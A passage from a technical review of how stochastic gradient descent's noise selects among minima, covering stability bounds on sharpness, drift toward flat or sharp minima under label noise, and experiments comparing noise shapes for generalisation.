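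Wu and colleagues trained VGG networks and ResNets of several depths on CIFAR-10, with $\eta=0.1$, a batch size of 64 and no explicit regularisation, until the loss was below 0.0001. The final Frobenius norm hardly depended on network size and stayed below the bound, though it came close for VGG-16 and VGG-19. The bound was tighter for smaller batches. At these settings it is 80 if $\mu=1$, but about 250 if $\mu=0.1$ and 800 if $\mu=0.01$, so it restricts ResNets, which have a smaller $\mu$, much less. The researchers then continued training from the minima SGD had found, but with a batch size of 4, which lowers the bound by a factor of four. The loss grew exponentially in every network they tried, even far from the minimum, where the linear approximation no longer applies.

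The bound is a necessary condition, so a minimum that satisfies it may still be unstable. Its proof ignores the full gradient, which can make the bound loose. Suppose that $n$ directions have curvature 1, the others are flat and the noise is exactly $2L\,H$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $B=64$, the bound allows $n$ up to 6,400, but including the full gradient lowers the limit to 1,216. The limit of Mori and colleagues for the same case is 1,282. The gap between the bound and the full calculation narrows at larger learning rates, and in this case the bound is exact at $\eta=1$.

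A second problem is that the definition uses the expected loss, which a few extreme runs can dominate. In a regression with one weight, a batch of one, standard normal inputs $x$ and no label noise, each step multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by $1-\eta x^2$. At a learning rate of $\eta=0.8$, the average squared distance grows by 32% per step, so the minimum is unstable by the definition. But the typical distance shrinks by more than a third per step, and almost every run converges. Typical runs fail to converge only above a learning rate of about 2.4. Larger batches reduce this discrepancy by making the multiplier less random. In the small models that Wu and colleagues tested, individual runs also escaped within about ten steps, so rare extreme runs do not fully explain the instability there.

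The theorem does not predict which stable minima SGD tends to reach, and it applies only to squared loss at zero training error. Within those limits it is the most solid of the escape results, because it requires neither small steps nor Gaussian noise, and its main prediction held in networks of realistic size.

### The direction of escape

Since the noise is strongest in steep directions, one would expect the parameters to leave along them. Gradient descent does so when its learning rate is too high, because the oscillation along the sharpest direction outgrows all the others. Wang and Wu showed that SGD behaves differently. They assume that the noise variance along each Hessian eigenvector is within constant factors of the loss times the curvature. If the learning rate is high enough for escape, they prove that the loss in all but the $k$ sharpest directions, divided by the loss in those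 $k$, soon becomes at least a constant times

$$\frac{\sum_{i>k}h_i^2}{\sum_{i\le k}h_i^2}.$$

The sums run over the Hessian's eigenvalues, from largest to smallest. When many directions are moderately steep, most of the loss during an escape can come from directions other than the sharpest. In the example with 1,000 directions the ratio is only 0.001, but a flat direction needs a long displacement to produce even a small loss. If the noise is exactly proportional to curvature, at least half of the squared distance that SGD travels during the escape is along the flat directions.

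In linear regression, the share of the loss outside the sharpest direction fell exponentially towards zero for gradient descent but stayed large for SGD. Wang and Wu also followed 50 escapes from a minimum in each of VGG-19 and ResNet-110, trained on CIFAR-10. SGD moved far outside the sharpest directions, while gradient descent stayed much closer to them. This conflicts with an assumption of Mori and colleagues that SGD moves only in the steep directions. Ignoring the flat directions has little effect on the calculated loss, but it misrepresents where the parameters go.

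Wang and Wu suggest that this explains why cyclical learning rates, which repeatedly rise and fall during training, lead to flat minima. Their example is the loss $w_2^2/2(w_1^2+1)$, which is zero along the line $w_2=0$ and flatter the further $w_1$ is from zero. Each rise in the learning rate pushes SGD out of the valley and moves it along $w_1$, and it tends to return at a flatter point. Gradient descent with the same schedule only oscillates in $w_2$. They leave open whether this happens in real networks.

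### Exploration and freezing

All these theories of escape start from a fixed minimum that SGD has already reached. But the landscape around the parameters changes throughout training, and the valley where SGD ends up may be determined long before the loss is near zero. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigates when this happens.

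In one experiment, a fully connected network was trained on handwritten digits using SGD with a batch size of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05. Copies of the network were made at various times and trained further with the full gradient. Without gradient noise, each copy descends within the valley where it starts, so its endpoint identifies the valley that SGD occupied when the copy was made. Flatness was measured as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. Copies made later in training ended at flatter points with lower test loss.

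Copies made after a certain time all ended at similar solutions. To define this freezing time, Yang and colleagues compared the sets of test images that the endpoints misclassify. The similarity of two endpoints is the number of images that both misclassify, divided by the number that at least one misclassifies. This measure ignores changes such as swapping two hidden units, which alter the weights but not the function. In most settings, freezing happened by the time training accuracy reached 100%. Over 20 runs, the endpoints became flatter until about the freezing time and changed much less after it.

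The experiment was repeated for learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs for each setting, all from the same starting weights. With a higher noise scale $\eta/B$, freezing came later (with time measured as the number of steps times the learning rate), the final solutions of different runs were further apart, and they were flatter on average. Test accuracy varied little, although the best of the 20 runs did better with stronger noise. The task is too easy to show much about generalisation.

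To explain the pattern, Yang and colleagues simulate a two-parameter loss in which a single valley splits during training into two equally deep branches, one flatter than the other. As training continues, both branches become flatter and the barrier between them grows. The noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, so the noise is weaker where the loss is flatter. Early on, the parameters often hop between the branches but spend more time in the flatter one, because its weaker noise makes it harder to leave, as in the theory of Xie and colleagues. Later, the barrier is too high and the noise too weak for more hops, so the parameters stay in one branch.

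Stronger noise has two opposite effects in this model. At any given time in training, it weakens the preference for the flat branch. Suppose the flat branch has half the curvature of the sharp one, and the barrier is 5 times the temperature in the sharp branch and 10 times the temperature in the flat one. The steady-state formula then puts the parameters in the flat branch 99.5% of the time. Doubling the noise halves both multiples, and the share falls to 94%. But stronger noise also delays freezing until the barrier is higher and the preference for the flat branch has had time to grow. In the simulations, with 2,000 runs per setting, the delay had the larger effect, so stronger noise led to the flat branch more often. This answers an objection to the equilibrium theories, which predict that more noise should make SGD less selective.

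Yang and colleagues argue that their mechanism differs from instability because both branches remain stable throughout. This is true of the simulation, but instability could also explain the network experiments, since a higher learning rate or a smaller batch lowers the limit on sharpness as well as delaying freezing. Both mechanisms could operate in the same run, with instability ruling out the sharpest valleys and hopping selecting among the others. The model also leaves out the noise's dependence on the loss. This dependence should make freezing more abrupt, since the noise fades as the network fits its data even where the curvature stays the same.

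The flatness figures need some caution because flatness also increased during the noise-free continuations. Yang and colleagues attribute this increase partly to the rescaling of weights in ReLU networks, which they argue affects all copies alike and so can't explain why later copies end up flatter. It is also uncertain whether SGD crosses barriers between valleys in these experiments. The endpoints form separate clusters, and the loss rises along the interpolated paths between them, but a curved path of low loss may still connect them. In that case SGD could reach flatter solutions by moving along a valley without escaping from it.

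## Drift among equally good solutions

When a network has more parameters than it needs, its best solutions form a connected valley floor on which the training loss is constant. SGD can drift steadily in one direction along this floor, even though the full gradient is zero there. Under squared loss there is no gradient noise along the floor either, because a small move along it changes none of the network's outputs on the training set. The drift takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps at learning rate $\eta$. This is slow, but when $\eta$ is small it is far faster than climbing over a barrier, which takes a time that grows exponentially in $1/\eta$.

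### Where the force comes from

This drift is easiest to see when training deliberately adds label noise. At every step, each target in the minibatch gets a fresh random error of variance $\sigma^2$, so the gradient noise persists even after the model fits the clean labels exactly. Each example's gradient is then a random number times $\nabla f_i$, which gives $C=\sigma^2G=\sigma^2H$.

Take a valley with one steep direction. Let $s$ be the position along the floor, $x$ the distance from it and $h(s)$ the curvature across it, so that the loss is $\tfrac12h(s)x^2$. The slope of this loss in the direction of the floor is $\tfrac12h'(s)x^2$. It is zero on the floor itself, but on both sides of it the slope has the same sign. The noise keeps $x$ fluctuating, so the average slope is $\tfrac12h'(s)$ times the variance of $x$. By the formula for the stationary spread, this variance is $\frac{\eta}{2B}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2h}{h}=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2B}$,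 and the average slope is

$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}\,h'(s).$$

The parameters therefore move as if the loss contained an extra term $\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}h(s)$, and they drift to where the valley is wider. With many steep directions, the curvatures add up and the extra term becomes $\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}\mathrm{Tr}(H)$. Each step moves the parameters by $\eta$ times the slope of this term, so the drift per step is proportional to $\eta^2$. Halving the learning rate means that drifting the same distance takes four times as many steps.

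### A model with two weights

Suppose the model has a single output $f=uv$, and the target is 1. The floor is the curve $uv=1$, and the trace of the Hessian on it is $u^2+v^2$. This is smallest, at 2, where $|u|=|v|$. Let $g$ be the derivative of the sampled loss with respect to the output. One step changes $u$ to $u-\eta gv$ and $v$ to $v-\eta gu$. Squaring and subtracting, the terms of first order in $\eta$ cancel, which leaves

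$$u^2-v^2\;\longrightarrow\;(1-\eta^2g^2)\,(u^2-v^2).$$

Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, derive this identity and use it to separate two timescales. The product $uv$ responds to the gradient at order $\eta$ and settles quickly. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps would leave the imbalance $u^2-v^2$ unchanged. With finite steps, the imbalance changes only at order $\eta^2$, and it always shrinks if the steps aren't too large.

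With labels of $1\pm1$, a batch size of one and $\eta=0.01$, $g^2$ averages about 1 near the minima, so the imbalance shrinks by about 0.01% per step. The table shows a run starting at $u=4$, $v=0.25$, ignoring the small fluctuations of $uv$ around 1.

| Steps | $u$ | $v$ | Trace of $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 16.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 6.2 |
| 20,000 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 2.9 |
| 50,000 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 2.0 |

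All four rows have the same clean loss and compute the same function. The product $uv$ recovers from a disturbance in 6 steps at the start of the run and in 50 at the end. The rate of drift agrees exactly with the valley calculation, which predicts that $u^2-v^2$ decreases by $\eta^2\sigma^2(u^2-v^2)$ per step.

Without label noise, $g$ goes to zero as the model fits its target, and the drift stops wherever the weights are at that point. Aladrah and colleagues also design a parametrisation so that the same kind of drift favours weights of $-1$ and $+1$, without a penalty in the loss.

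### From a local result to the whole valley

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, discovered this effect for networks of any width and depth with smooth activations, trained under squared loss with fresh label noise. Their regulariser is the mean squared length of the output gradients, which equals $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ at zero error. They start SGD close to a zero-error solution and follow it for about $\eta^{-1.6}$ steps. If the regulariser has a nonzero slope there along the set of zero-error solutions, the parameters move a distance of at least order $\eta^{0.4}$, and the regulariser falls by the same order. Otherwise, the parameters stay within $\eta^{0.44}$ of the solution.

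For $\eta=0.0001$ this means following SGD for 2.5 million steps while it moves a distance of order 0.025, so the theorem establishes the direction of the drift but not where it leads. Their experiments followed the drift further. In one, the task was to recover a $100\times100$ matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements by fitting a product $UU^{\top}$ with a full-sized $U$. Training error quickly reached zero with or without label noise. Test error stayed high without label noise, but with it fell to zero over a time proportional to $1/\eta^2$. The regulariser here is proportional to the sum of the singular values of $UU^{\top}$, and minimising that sum is a standard way to find low-rank matrices.

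To get beyond a single neighbourhood, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, chain many local analyses together, moving the reference point each time. They show that SGD with label noise follows gradient descent on $L+\lambda R$, up to small fluctuations, where

$$\lambda=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B},\qquad R=-\frac{1}{2\eta}\,\mathrm{Tr}\log\!\left(I-\tfrac{\eta}{2}H\right).$$

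For small $\eta$, $R$ is a quarter of the trace of $H$, as in the valley calculation. The logarithm comes from the discrete-step factor $1/(1-\eta h/2)$, which enlarges the fluctuations in steep directions and so strengthens the force away from them. For an eigenvalue at half the stability limit of $2/\eta$, the penalty is 39% larger than the trace alone gives, and at 95% of the limit it is about three times as large. Large learning rates therefore penalise the largest eigenvalues disproportionately, in addition to their effect through $\eta/B$.

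The guarantee is only that a run starting near a low-loss solution will at some time come close to a point where the gradient of $L/\lambda+R$ is nearly zero, which could be a saddle rather than a minimum. In experiments that started from two poor minima of an 18-layer residual network, label noise led training to flatter minima, and test accuracy improved along the way.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, describe the whole path along the valley floor. They measure time in units of $1/\eta^2$ steps and let $\eta$ go to zero. To remove the fast motion across the valley, they track $\Phi(\theta)$, the point on the floor that the parameters would reach if they followed the full gradient from $\theta$ with infinitely small steps. The fast descent doesn't change $\Phi$, so only the slow motion remains. In the limit, this motion follows a stochastic differential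 equation on the floor, which holds for any noise covariance.

For label noise, the limit contains no randomness, and the parameters move down the slope of $\tfrac14\sigma^2\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ along the floor. Isotropic noise also acts in the flat directions, so the parameters wander at random over the floor, with a drift that lowers the sum of the logarithms of the non-zero eigenvalues. Halving an eigenvalue of 0.01 reduces this sum as much as halving an eigenvalue of 100, but it barely changes the trace. So whether SGD drifts towards flat minima, and by which measure of flatness, depends on the covariance of the noise.

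### Sparse solutions

This choice of minimum can change the predictions on new data. Suppose we write each of the $d$ weights of a linear model as a product, $w_i=u_iv_i$. For a given $w_i$, $u_i^2+v_i^2$ is smallest when $|u_i|=|v_i|$, where it equals $2|w_i|$. If the inputs all have the same mean square, the trace of $H$ along the floor is proportional to $\sum_i(u_i^2+v_i^2)$, so minimising it also minimises $\sum_i|w_i|$, the $\ell_1$ norm. Among weight vectors that fit the data, the one with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm tends to have many weights equal to zero, and it can equal the true weight vector exactly if few of the true weights are non-zero.

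Li and colleagues prove this for an equivalent parametrisation, $w_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$, with $k$ non-zero weights among $d$. With label noise and a small enough learning rate, SGD recovers the true weights from on the order of $k\ln d$ examples, starting from almost any point. Gradient descent from a very large starting point needs on the order of $d$ examples. With 10,000 weights, 5 of them non-zero, SGD needs 46 examples times an unspecified constant. Gradient descent from a very large starting point, even with 1,000 examples, would still have at least 90% of the error of a model that always predicts zero.

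*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compares label noise with isotropic Gaussian noise in the model $w_i=v_i^2$ to examine whether it matters that the noise comes from the labels. Its explanation starts from two random walks with no gradient. In one, each step multiplies $v$ by $1+\eta$ or $1-\eta$ with equal probability. In the other, each step adds zero-mean Gaussian noise of fixed variance to $v$. Both leave the average of $v$ unchanged, but the additive walk only spreads out, while a typical multiplicative walk shrinks towards zero because an up-step and a down-step together multiply $v$ by $1-\eta^2$. With $\eta=0.1$, a typical multiplicative walk that starts at 1 has fallen to about 0.007 after 1,000 steps, and a few rare runs with enormous values keep the average at 1.

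Label noise acts like the multiplicative walk, since the noise on each $v_i$ is proportional to $v_i$. Small weights therefore get trapped near zero unless fitting the data makes them grow. HaoChen and colleagues point out that the noise must differ between coordinates for this to work well. If every weight got the same amount of noise, set only by the overall size of the weights, small weights would get too much and large ones too little.

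They prove that SGD with label noise recovers the true weights, of which only $r$ are non-zero, from roughly $r^2$ examples, using a learning rate that falls in three stages. For Gaussian noise, they prove that even when all the true weights are zero, Langevin dynamics most likely has no stationary distribution at any temperature if there are at most a third as many examples as weights. The solution at zero is the flattest, but the slightly sharper solutions with large weights have infinite total volume.

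Neither theorem is close to practice. The positive theorem requires label noise of at least order $\tau^2d^2$, where $\tau$ is the starting size of the weights. For $d=100$ and $\tau=1$ this is 10,000, while the labels are only a few units in size. The negative theorem depends on the weights being unconstrained, and even a weak penalty on their size would make the volume finite. The simulation, with 100 weights, 5 of them non-zero, and 40 examples, is more persuasive. Label noise of size 1 and simulated minibatch noise both led to better solutions than Gaussian noise of any strength that HaoChen and colleagues tried, and with Gaussian noise the weights eventually diverged.

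Ordinary minibatch noise can have a similar effect without noisy labels, but only while the loss is still falling. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, write each weight as $w=p^2-q^2$ and start with $p=q=\alpha$. An SGD step on an example with error $e$ and input $x$ multiplies $p$ by $1-\eta ex$ and $q$ by $1+\eta ex$, multiplying their product by $1-\eta^2e^2x^2$. Gradient descent uses the average of $ex$ over all examples instead, and the product shrinks much less because positive and negative terms cancel in this average.

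The product $pq$ matters because it determines which solution training picks. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent from a small $\alpha$ leads to a solution with a small $\ell_1$ norm, and from a large $\alpha$ to one with a small $\ell_2$ norm (the root of the sum of squares), which is usually not sparse. Pesme and colleagues prove, for the differential-equation version of SGD with small steps, that the final solution is the one gradient descent would select from a smaller start,

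$$\alpha_\infty=\alpha\,\exp\!\left(-2\eta\,\overline{x^2}\int_0^\infty L\,dt\right),$$

where $\overline{x^2}$ is the mean square of the input belonging to that weight. The integral is the total loss accumulated during training, so slower convergence gives a sparser solution. Label noise adds a constant to the loss in the integral for as long as it is switched on.

They tested this on 40 examples with 100 inputs, 5 of which mattered. SGD had a lower validation loss than gradient descent for every starting size they tried, and the sparsifying effects of the two methods differed by more than a factor of ten. They also calculated $\alpha_\infty$ from an SGD run and started gradient descent there. It ended at the same solution as SGD, which strongly supports the mechanism. Their claim that SGD's solution always generalises better is too broad, though, because a bias towards sparsity helps only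 if the true solution is close to sparse.

A later result seems to conflict with this. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that minibatch noise slows the stages in which a deep linear network learns but doesn't change their order. Without label noise, SGD ends where gradient descent with infinitely small steps would. But their calculation assumes that successive layers are balanced. For the two-weight model this means $|u|=|v|$, so the imbalance is zero and multiplying it by $1-\eta^2g^2$ has no effect. Their experiments without exact balance gave qualitatively similar results, but they used small starting weights, which leave little imbalance to remove.

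### A modified loss

These calculations all concern particular kinds of noise or model. Smith and colleagues derived a more general expression from the smooth path that an epoch of SGD follows. To first order in $\eta$, this is the path of gradient descent, and the implicit regularisation appears at the next order.

One step of gradient descent on the full training set changes $\theta$ by $-\eta\nabla L$. A smooth path that follows $-\nabla L$ for a time $\eta$ ends at a slightly different point, because the gradient changes along the way, which adds $\tfrac12\eta^2H\nabla L$ to the change in $\theta$. Since $H\nabla L=\tfrac12\nabla\|\nabla L\|^2$, adding the small term $\tfrac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2$ to the loss that the path follows cancels this difference, and the path then ends where the step does.

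Now take an epoch of SGD with $m$ shuffled minibatches, and let $g_i$ and $H_i$ be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on minibatch $i$. By the time SGD gets to minibatch $i$, the earlier minibatches have moved the parameters, and this changes the gradient by $-\eta H_i\sum_j g_j$, where the sum runs over the earlier ones. In a random order, each minibatch comes before any other half of the time. The average second-order part of the epoch's displacement is therefore

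$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{i\ne j}H_ig_j=\frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big(m^2H\nabla L-\sum_iH_ig_i\Big).$$

The smooth path over a time $m\eta$ produces the first term in the brackets on its own. The second term is a sum of gradients again, because $H_ig_i=\tfrac12\nabla\|g_i\|^2$. Spreading it over the time $m\eta$ gives the modified loss

$$\tilde L=L+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2\;\approx\;L+\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2+\frac{\eta}{4B}\mathrm{Tr}(C),$$

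where the expectation is over the minibatches. Gradient descent has the middle term too, but this vanishes at every minimum. The last term is specific to SGD and favours minima at which the examples disagree least about the gradient. If $C=\sigma^2H$, it is $\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, the same as the label-noise result. If the model fits every example perfectly, it is zero all along the floor, so there is no preference.

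The derivation drops terms that grow with the distance covered in an epoch, so it needs $m\eta$ times the curvature to be small. On CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, $m\eta$ is 39, so the condition fails for any curvature large enough to matter. The derivation also relies on shuffling. If the noise is instead independent and isotropic with constant strength, $\mathrm{Tr}(C)$ is the same everywhere and the formula predicts no preference among minima, but the limit that Li and colleagues derived contains a drift.

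Damian and colleagues found that, for general noise, the parameters still drift down the slope of a weighted sum of curvatures, but the weights depend on the noise and the Hessian at the current point. The drift therefore may not keep lowering any fixed function. They constructed an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever along the set of minima, which would be impossible if it were descending a fixed modified loss.

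### When the label noise is unequal

In the label-noise results above, the model has one output, and lower gradient noise means lower curvature. This need not hold with several outputs, as Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) showed for deep linear networks in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* These networks multiply the input by a series of weight matrices. The labels come from a fixed linear map plus noise whose variance may differ between outputs. They treat the modified loss as the objective of SGD, crediting it to Smith and colleagues and to Roberts (2021), in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*, among others. For very small $\eta$, the minimisers of the modified loss are the minima of $L$ with the smallest gradient fluctuation, $\mathrm{Tr}(C)$.

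At such a minimum, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the squared output gradients over all outputs. $\mathrm{Tr}(C)$ is the same sum, with each term weighted by the noise variance of its output. When all the variances are equal, the flattest minimum also has the least fluctuation. When they differ, SGD can lower the fluctuation by shrinking the gradients of the noisier outputs and increasing those of the less noisy ones, even if this raises the total curvature.

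Suppose, for example, that a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs reproduces its inputs, which are independent with variance 1. Hidden unit $i$ receives input $i$ with weight $a_i$ and sends its activity to output $i$ with weight $1/a_i$. All other weights are zero. Any non-zero $a_1$ and $a_2$ give the same function. The noise variance is 1 on the first output and 100 on the second.

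| Minimum | $a_1^2$ | $a_2^2$ | $\mathrm{Tr}(C)$ | Trace of $H$ | Largest eigenvalue of $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattest | 1 | 1 | 404 | 8 | 2 |
| Least fluctuation | 0.14 | 1.41 | 313 | 18.7 | 8.5 |

The first hidden unit accounts for most of the change. Its weight to the noisy output is zero but still receives a noisy gradient proportional to the unit's activity. SGD reduces this noise by making the activity small, so the unit's weight to the quiet output must become large to compensate, which makes the minimum sharp. The valley calculation from the start of this section gives the same drift, so the conclusion in this example doesn't depend on the shuffling argument.

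When the variance ratio is 10,000 instead of 100, the trace at the selected minimum is about 146, while the flattest minimum still has a trace of 8. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a given task, the trace grows at least as fast as the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest noise variance, and at most in proportion to the ratio itself, so SGD can prefer arbitrarily sharp minima. The final sharpness doesn't depend on the starting point. A run sharpens if it starts at a point flatter than the selected minimum and flattens if it starts at a sharper one, so the direction in which curvature changes during training doesn't by itself show whether SGD prefers flat or sharp minima.

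They then trained deep linear, fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks on regression and classification tasks. They measured sharpness by the trace of $H$ relative to a run with equal label noise, and in all four architectures more unequal noise led to a sharper solution. The increase levelled off at very unequal noise, which they attribute to runs too short to reach the sharpest minima. In the linear case they also switched from SGD to the full gradient partway through, and the sharpening stopped. Curvature can also rise under gradient descent for unrelated reasons, so this is good evidence that gradient noise caused the sharpening.

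The experimenters set the noise themselves, so these experiments don't measure how unequal it is in ordinary data. Xu and colleagues suggest that the noise may be extremely unequal in language, because words such as "the" are easier to predict than nouns and verbs. If so, their account would partly explain why transformers move to sharper regions as they train.

The claim also holds only for small learning rates. The theory identifies the minimum that SGD favours as $\eta$ goes to zero, but not how or how fast SGD gets there. At larger learning rates, SGD may be unable to stay at a sharp minimum. In the example, gradient descent is stable at the flattest minimum for learning rates up to 1, but at the minimum with the least fluctuation only up to about 0.23. The logarithmic penalty of Damian and colleagues suggests that the pull away from the steepest directions would strengthen before that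 point. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a very large learning rate might suppress the preference for sharpness, but leave this case open.

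## Does the shape of the noise improve generalisation?

The theory so far describes where the noise moves the parameters. We need separate evidence to tell whether this improves predictions on new data, because flat minima don't always generalise better, and SGD can even be biased towards sharp ones when label noise is unequal. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that replace minibatch noise with artificial noise that differs from it in one respect, such as strength, shape or distribution.

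### Equal strength, different shapes

Zhu and colleagues designed a comparison that much later work builds on. Their training set held 1,000 FashionMNIST clothing images with correct labels and another 200 with random labels. They trained a network of 11,330 parameters with full-batch gradient descent for 3,000 steps, until training accuracy reached 100%. By then the network had also memorised the random labels, and such solutions usually generalise poorly. They then continued training in eight ways, all with a learning rate of 0.07, and with a batch size of 20 for SGD.

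| Noise added to the full gradient | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Stayed |
| Isotropic, best of five fixed strengths | Stayed |
| Isotropic, as strong as SGD's | Stayed |
| SGD's variance for each parameter, without correlations | Stayed |
| Along the 20 leading eigenvectors of $C$ | Escaped |
| Along the 20 leading eigenvectors of $H$ | Escaped |
| Along the top eigenvector of $H$ | Escaped |
| Minibatch noise (ordinary SGD) | Escaped |

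Noise strength here means the trace of the noise covariance. The runs that escaped did so within the first 50 steps, which fits escape from an unstable minimum better than a slow climb over a barrier. They ended at flatter points, where adding random noise of standard deviation 0.01 to the weights raised the loss less, and they did better on test data.

The fourth row is the most informative because its noise gives each weight exactly the variance it has under SGD, yet the network stayed where it was. A steep direction usually combines many weights, and independent noise on those weights mostly cancels along it, so correlations in the noise across weights seem to be essential.

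Zhu and colleagues print the scaling factor $\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}H/(B\,\mathrm{Tr}C)}$ for the first of their two kinds of noise built from $H$, but matching the strength of SGD's noise requires $\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}C/(B\,\mathrm{Tr}H)}$. The factor for the second is inverted in the same way. This is probably a misprint. If it isn't, the noise in those two runs did not match SGD's in strength. The run with the leading eigenvectors of $C$ doesn't depend on this formula, and it also escaped.

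The larger limitation is that the experiment starts from a bad solution that full-batch training has already reached. It shows that noise of the right shape can help a network escape such a solution, but ordinary training starts from random weights and might never go near one.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network with 9.75 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 and on 25,000 photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection. They left out weight decay, dropout, normalisation and data augmentation. After 3,000 steps of full-batch training on SVHN and 4,000 on CIFAR-10, they continued with a learning rate of 0.05 and, for SGD, a batch size of 100. SGD generalised better than full-batch descent and than isotropic or diagonal noise. The noise built from eigenvectors took too much computation to test at this size, so the results show that the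 simple substitutes fail but don't show that any aligned noise would succeed.

### Same covariance, different distributions

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, generate noise with the same covariance as SGD noise without computing eigenvectors. A minibatch gradient is a weighted sum of all $N$ single-example gradients, with weight $1/B$ on the examples in the batch and zero on the rest. Drawing the weights from another distribution with the same mean and covariance changes the distribution of the gradient noise but keeps its covariance $C/B$. To implement this, one multiplies each example's loss by its random weight, adds up the results and differentiates once.

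With 1,000 examples and a batch of 20, SGD gives 20 examples a weight of 0.05 and the other 980 a weight of zero, so the weights have a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of about 0.007. Gaussian weights with the same mean and standard deviation are negative about 44% of the time, and the step pushes the loss up on the examples with negative weights. Such an unusual procedure may well generalise differently from SGD.

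Wu, Hu and colleagues compared SGD with three substitutes that weight the training examples randomly: Gaussian weights, weights that include or exclude each example independently, and Gaussian weights on a random subset of examples. All three generalised about as well as SGD, and the Gaussian version converged faster. The experiments used a small convolutional network on 1,000 FashionMNIST images, VGG-11 on 25,000 SVHN images, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Li, Malladi and Arora similarly found that Gaussian noise with a matched covariance reproduced SGD's test accuracy.

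The result also clarifies why diagonal noise failed. Diagonal noise is drawn independently for each weight, so it lacks the correlations between weights that SGD noise has. Noise drawn independently for each example keeps these correlations because it is multiplied by the single-example gradients.

For linear regression on fresh data, Wu, Hu and colleagues prove that the same upper bound on the test error holds for small-batch SGD and for large batches with suitable random weights. The proof uses the fact that the gradient of a quadratic loss is linear in the parameters, so the average loss depends only on the mean and covariance of the noise. For neural networks, whose loss is not quadratic, the evidence comes from the three experiments. The researchers also doubt that escape from minima explains SGD's advantage in normal training, because the loss and accuracy don't jump late in training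 as they would if the network were leaving one minimum for another.

### Adding noise to large batches

If large batches generalise worse because they lack noise, one could add the missing part. For a small batch of size $B_S$ and a large one of size $B_L$, the missing part has covariance

$$\left(\frac1{B_S}-\frac1{B_L}\right)C.$$

Matching the noise of a batch of 128 with a batch of 4,096 means adding 97% of the small batch's noise covariance. Wen, Luk and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Large-Batch Stochastic Gradient Descent with Structured Covariance Noise*, tried this with the empirical Fisher matrix in place of the gradient covariance $C$. With the full matrix, a 44-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 reached 93.22% accuracy, against 93.42% for the small batch. It also trained as slowly as the small batch, so the large batch lost its speed advantage.

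They therefore kept only the diagonal of the matrix. For a quadratic loss, they show that the number of steps to reach a given error depends on $\mathrm{Tr}(HC)$, the indicator that governs the start of an escape. Dropping the correlations makes this trace smaller. The smaller trace left diagonal noise stuck in the experiment of Zhu and colleagues, but it is an advantage for training quickly.

The next table gives validation accuracy in percent for five of the nine settings, averaged over three runs with the same number of epochs. The isotropic noise has the same total variance as the diagonal noise.

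| Data and network | Small batch | Large batch | Large + isotropic | Large + diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, LeNet | 91.15 | 88.89 | 90.29 | 90.79 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 93.25 | 91.81 | 92.91 | 93.19 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.83 | 69.45 | 71.35 | 72.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-44 | 93.42 | 91.93 | 92.33 | 92.88 |
| CIFAR-100, wider ResNet-44 | 75.55 | 73.13 | 73.77 | 74.26 |

Diagonal noise did better than isotropic noise in all seven settings that tested both, so the shape does matter. However, isotropic noise closed between a quarter and three quarters of the gap in the five settings above. This conflicts with the earlier experiment, where isotropic noise failed completely. But the networks in that experiment started from a memorised solution, whereas Wen and colleagues trained from the start and tuned the learning rate for each method. Their large-batch runs took 1/32 as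 many steps as the small-batch runs, so part of the gap may not be due to noise.

In *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, Mori and Ueda (2020) amplify the minibatch noise without changing the learning rate or batch size. On real data sets, large batches with the amplified noise generalised better than small batches.

### The best shape according to a generalisation bound

These experiments compare a few shapes that researchers happened to choose. One can also ask which shape is best in theory. In 2021, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Optimizing Information-theoretical Generalization Bounds via Anisotropic Noise in SGLD*, answered this for minibatch training with extra Gaussian noise of any covariance, a broader version of SGLD. Their starting point is an upper limit on the generalisation error, the average difference between test loss and training loss:

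$$\text{generalisation error}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\tfrac{(a_2-a_1)^2}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)},$$

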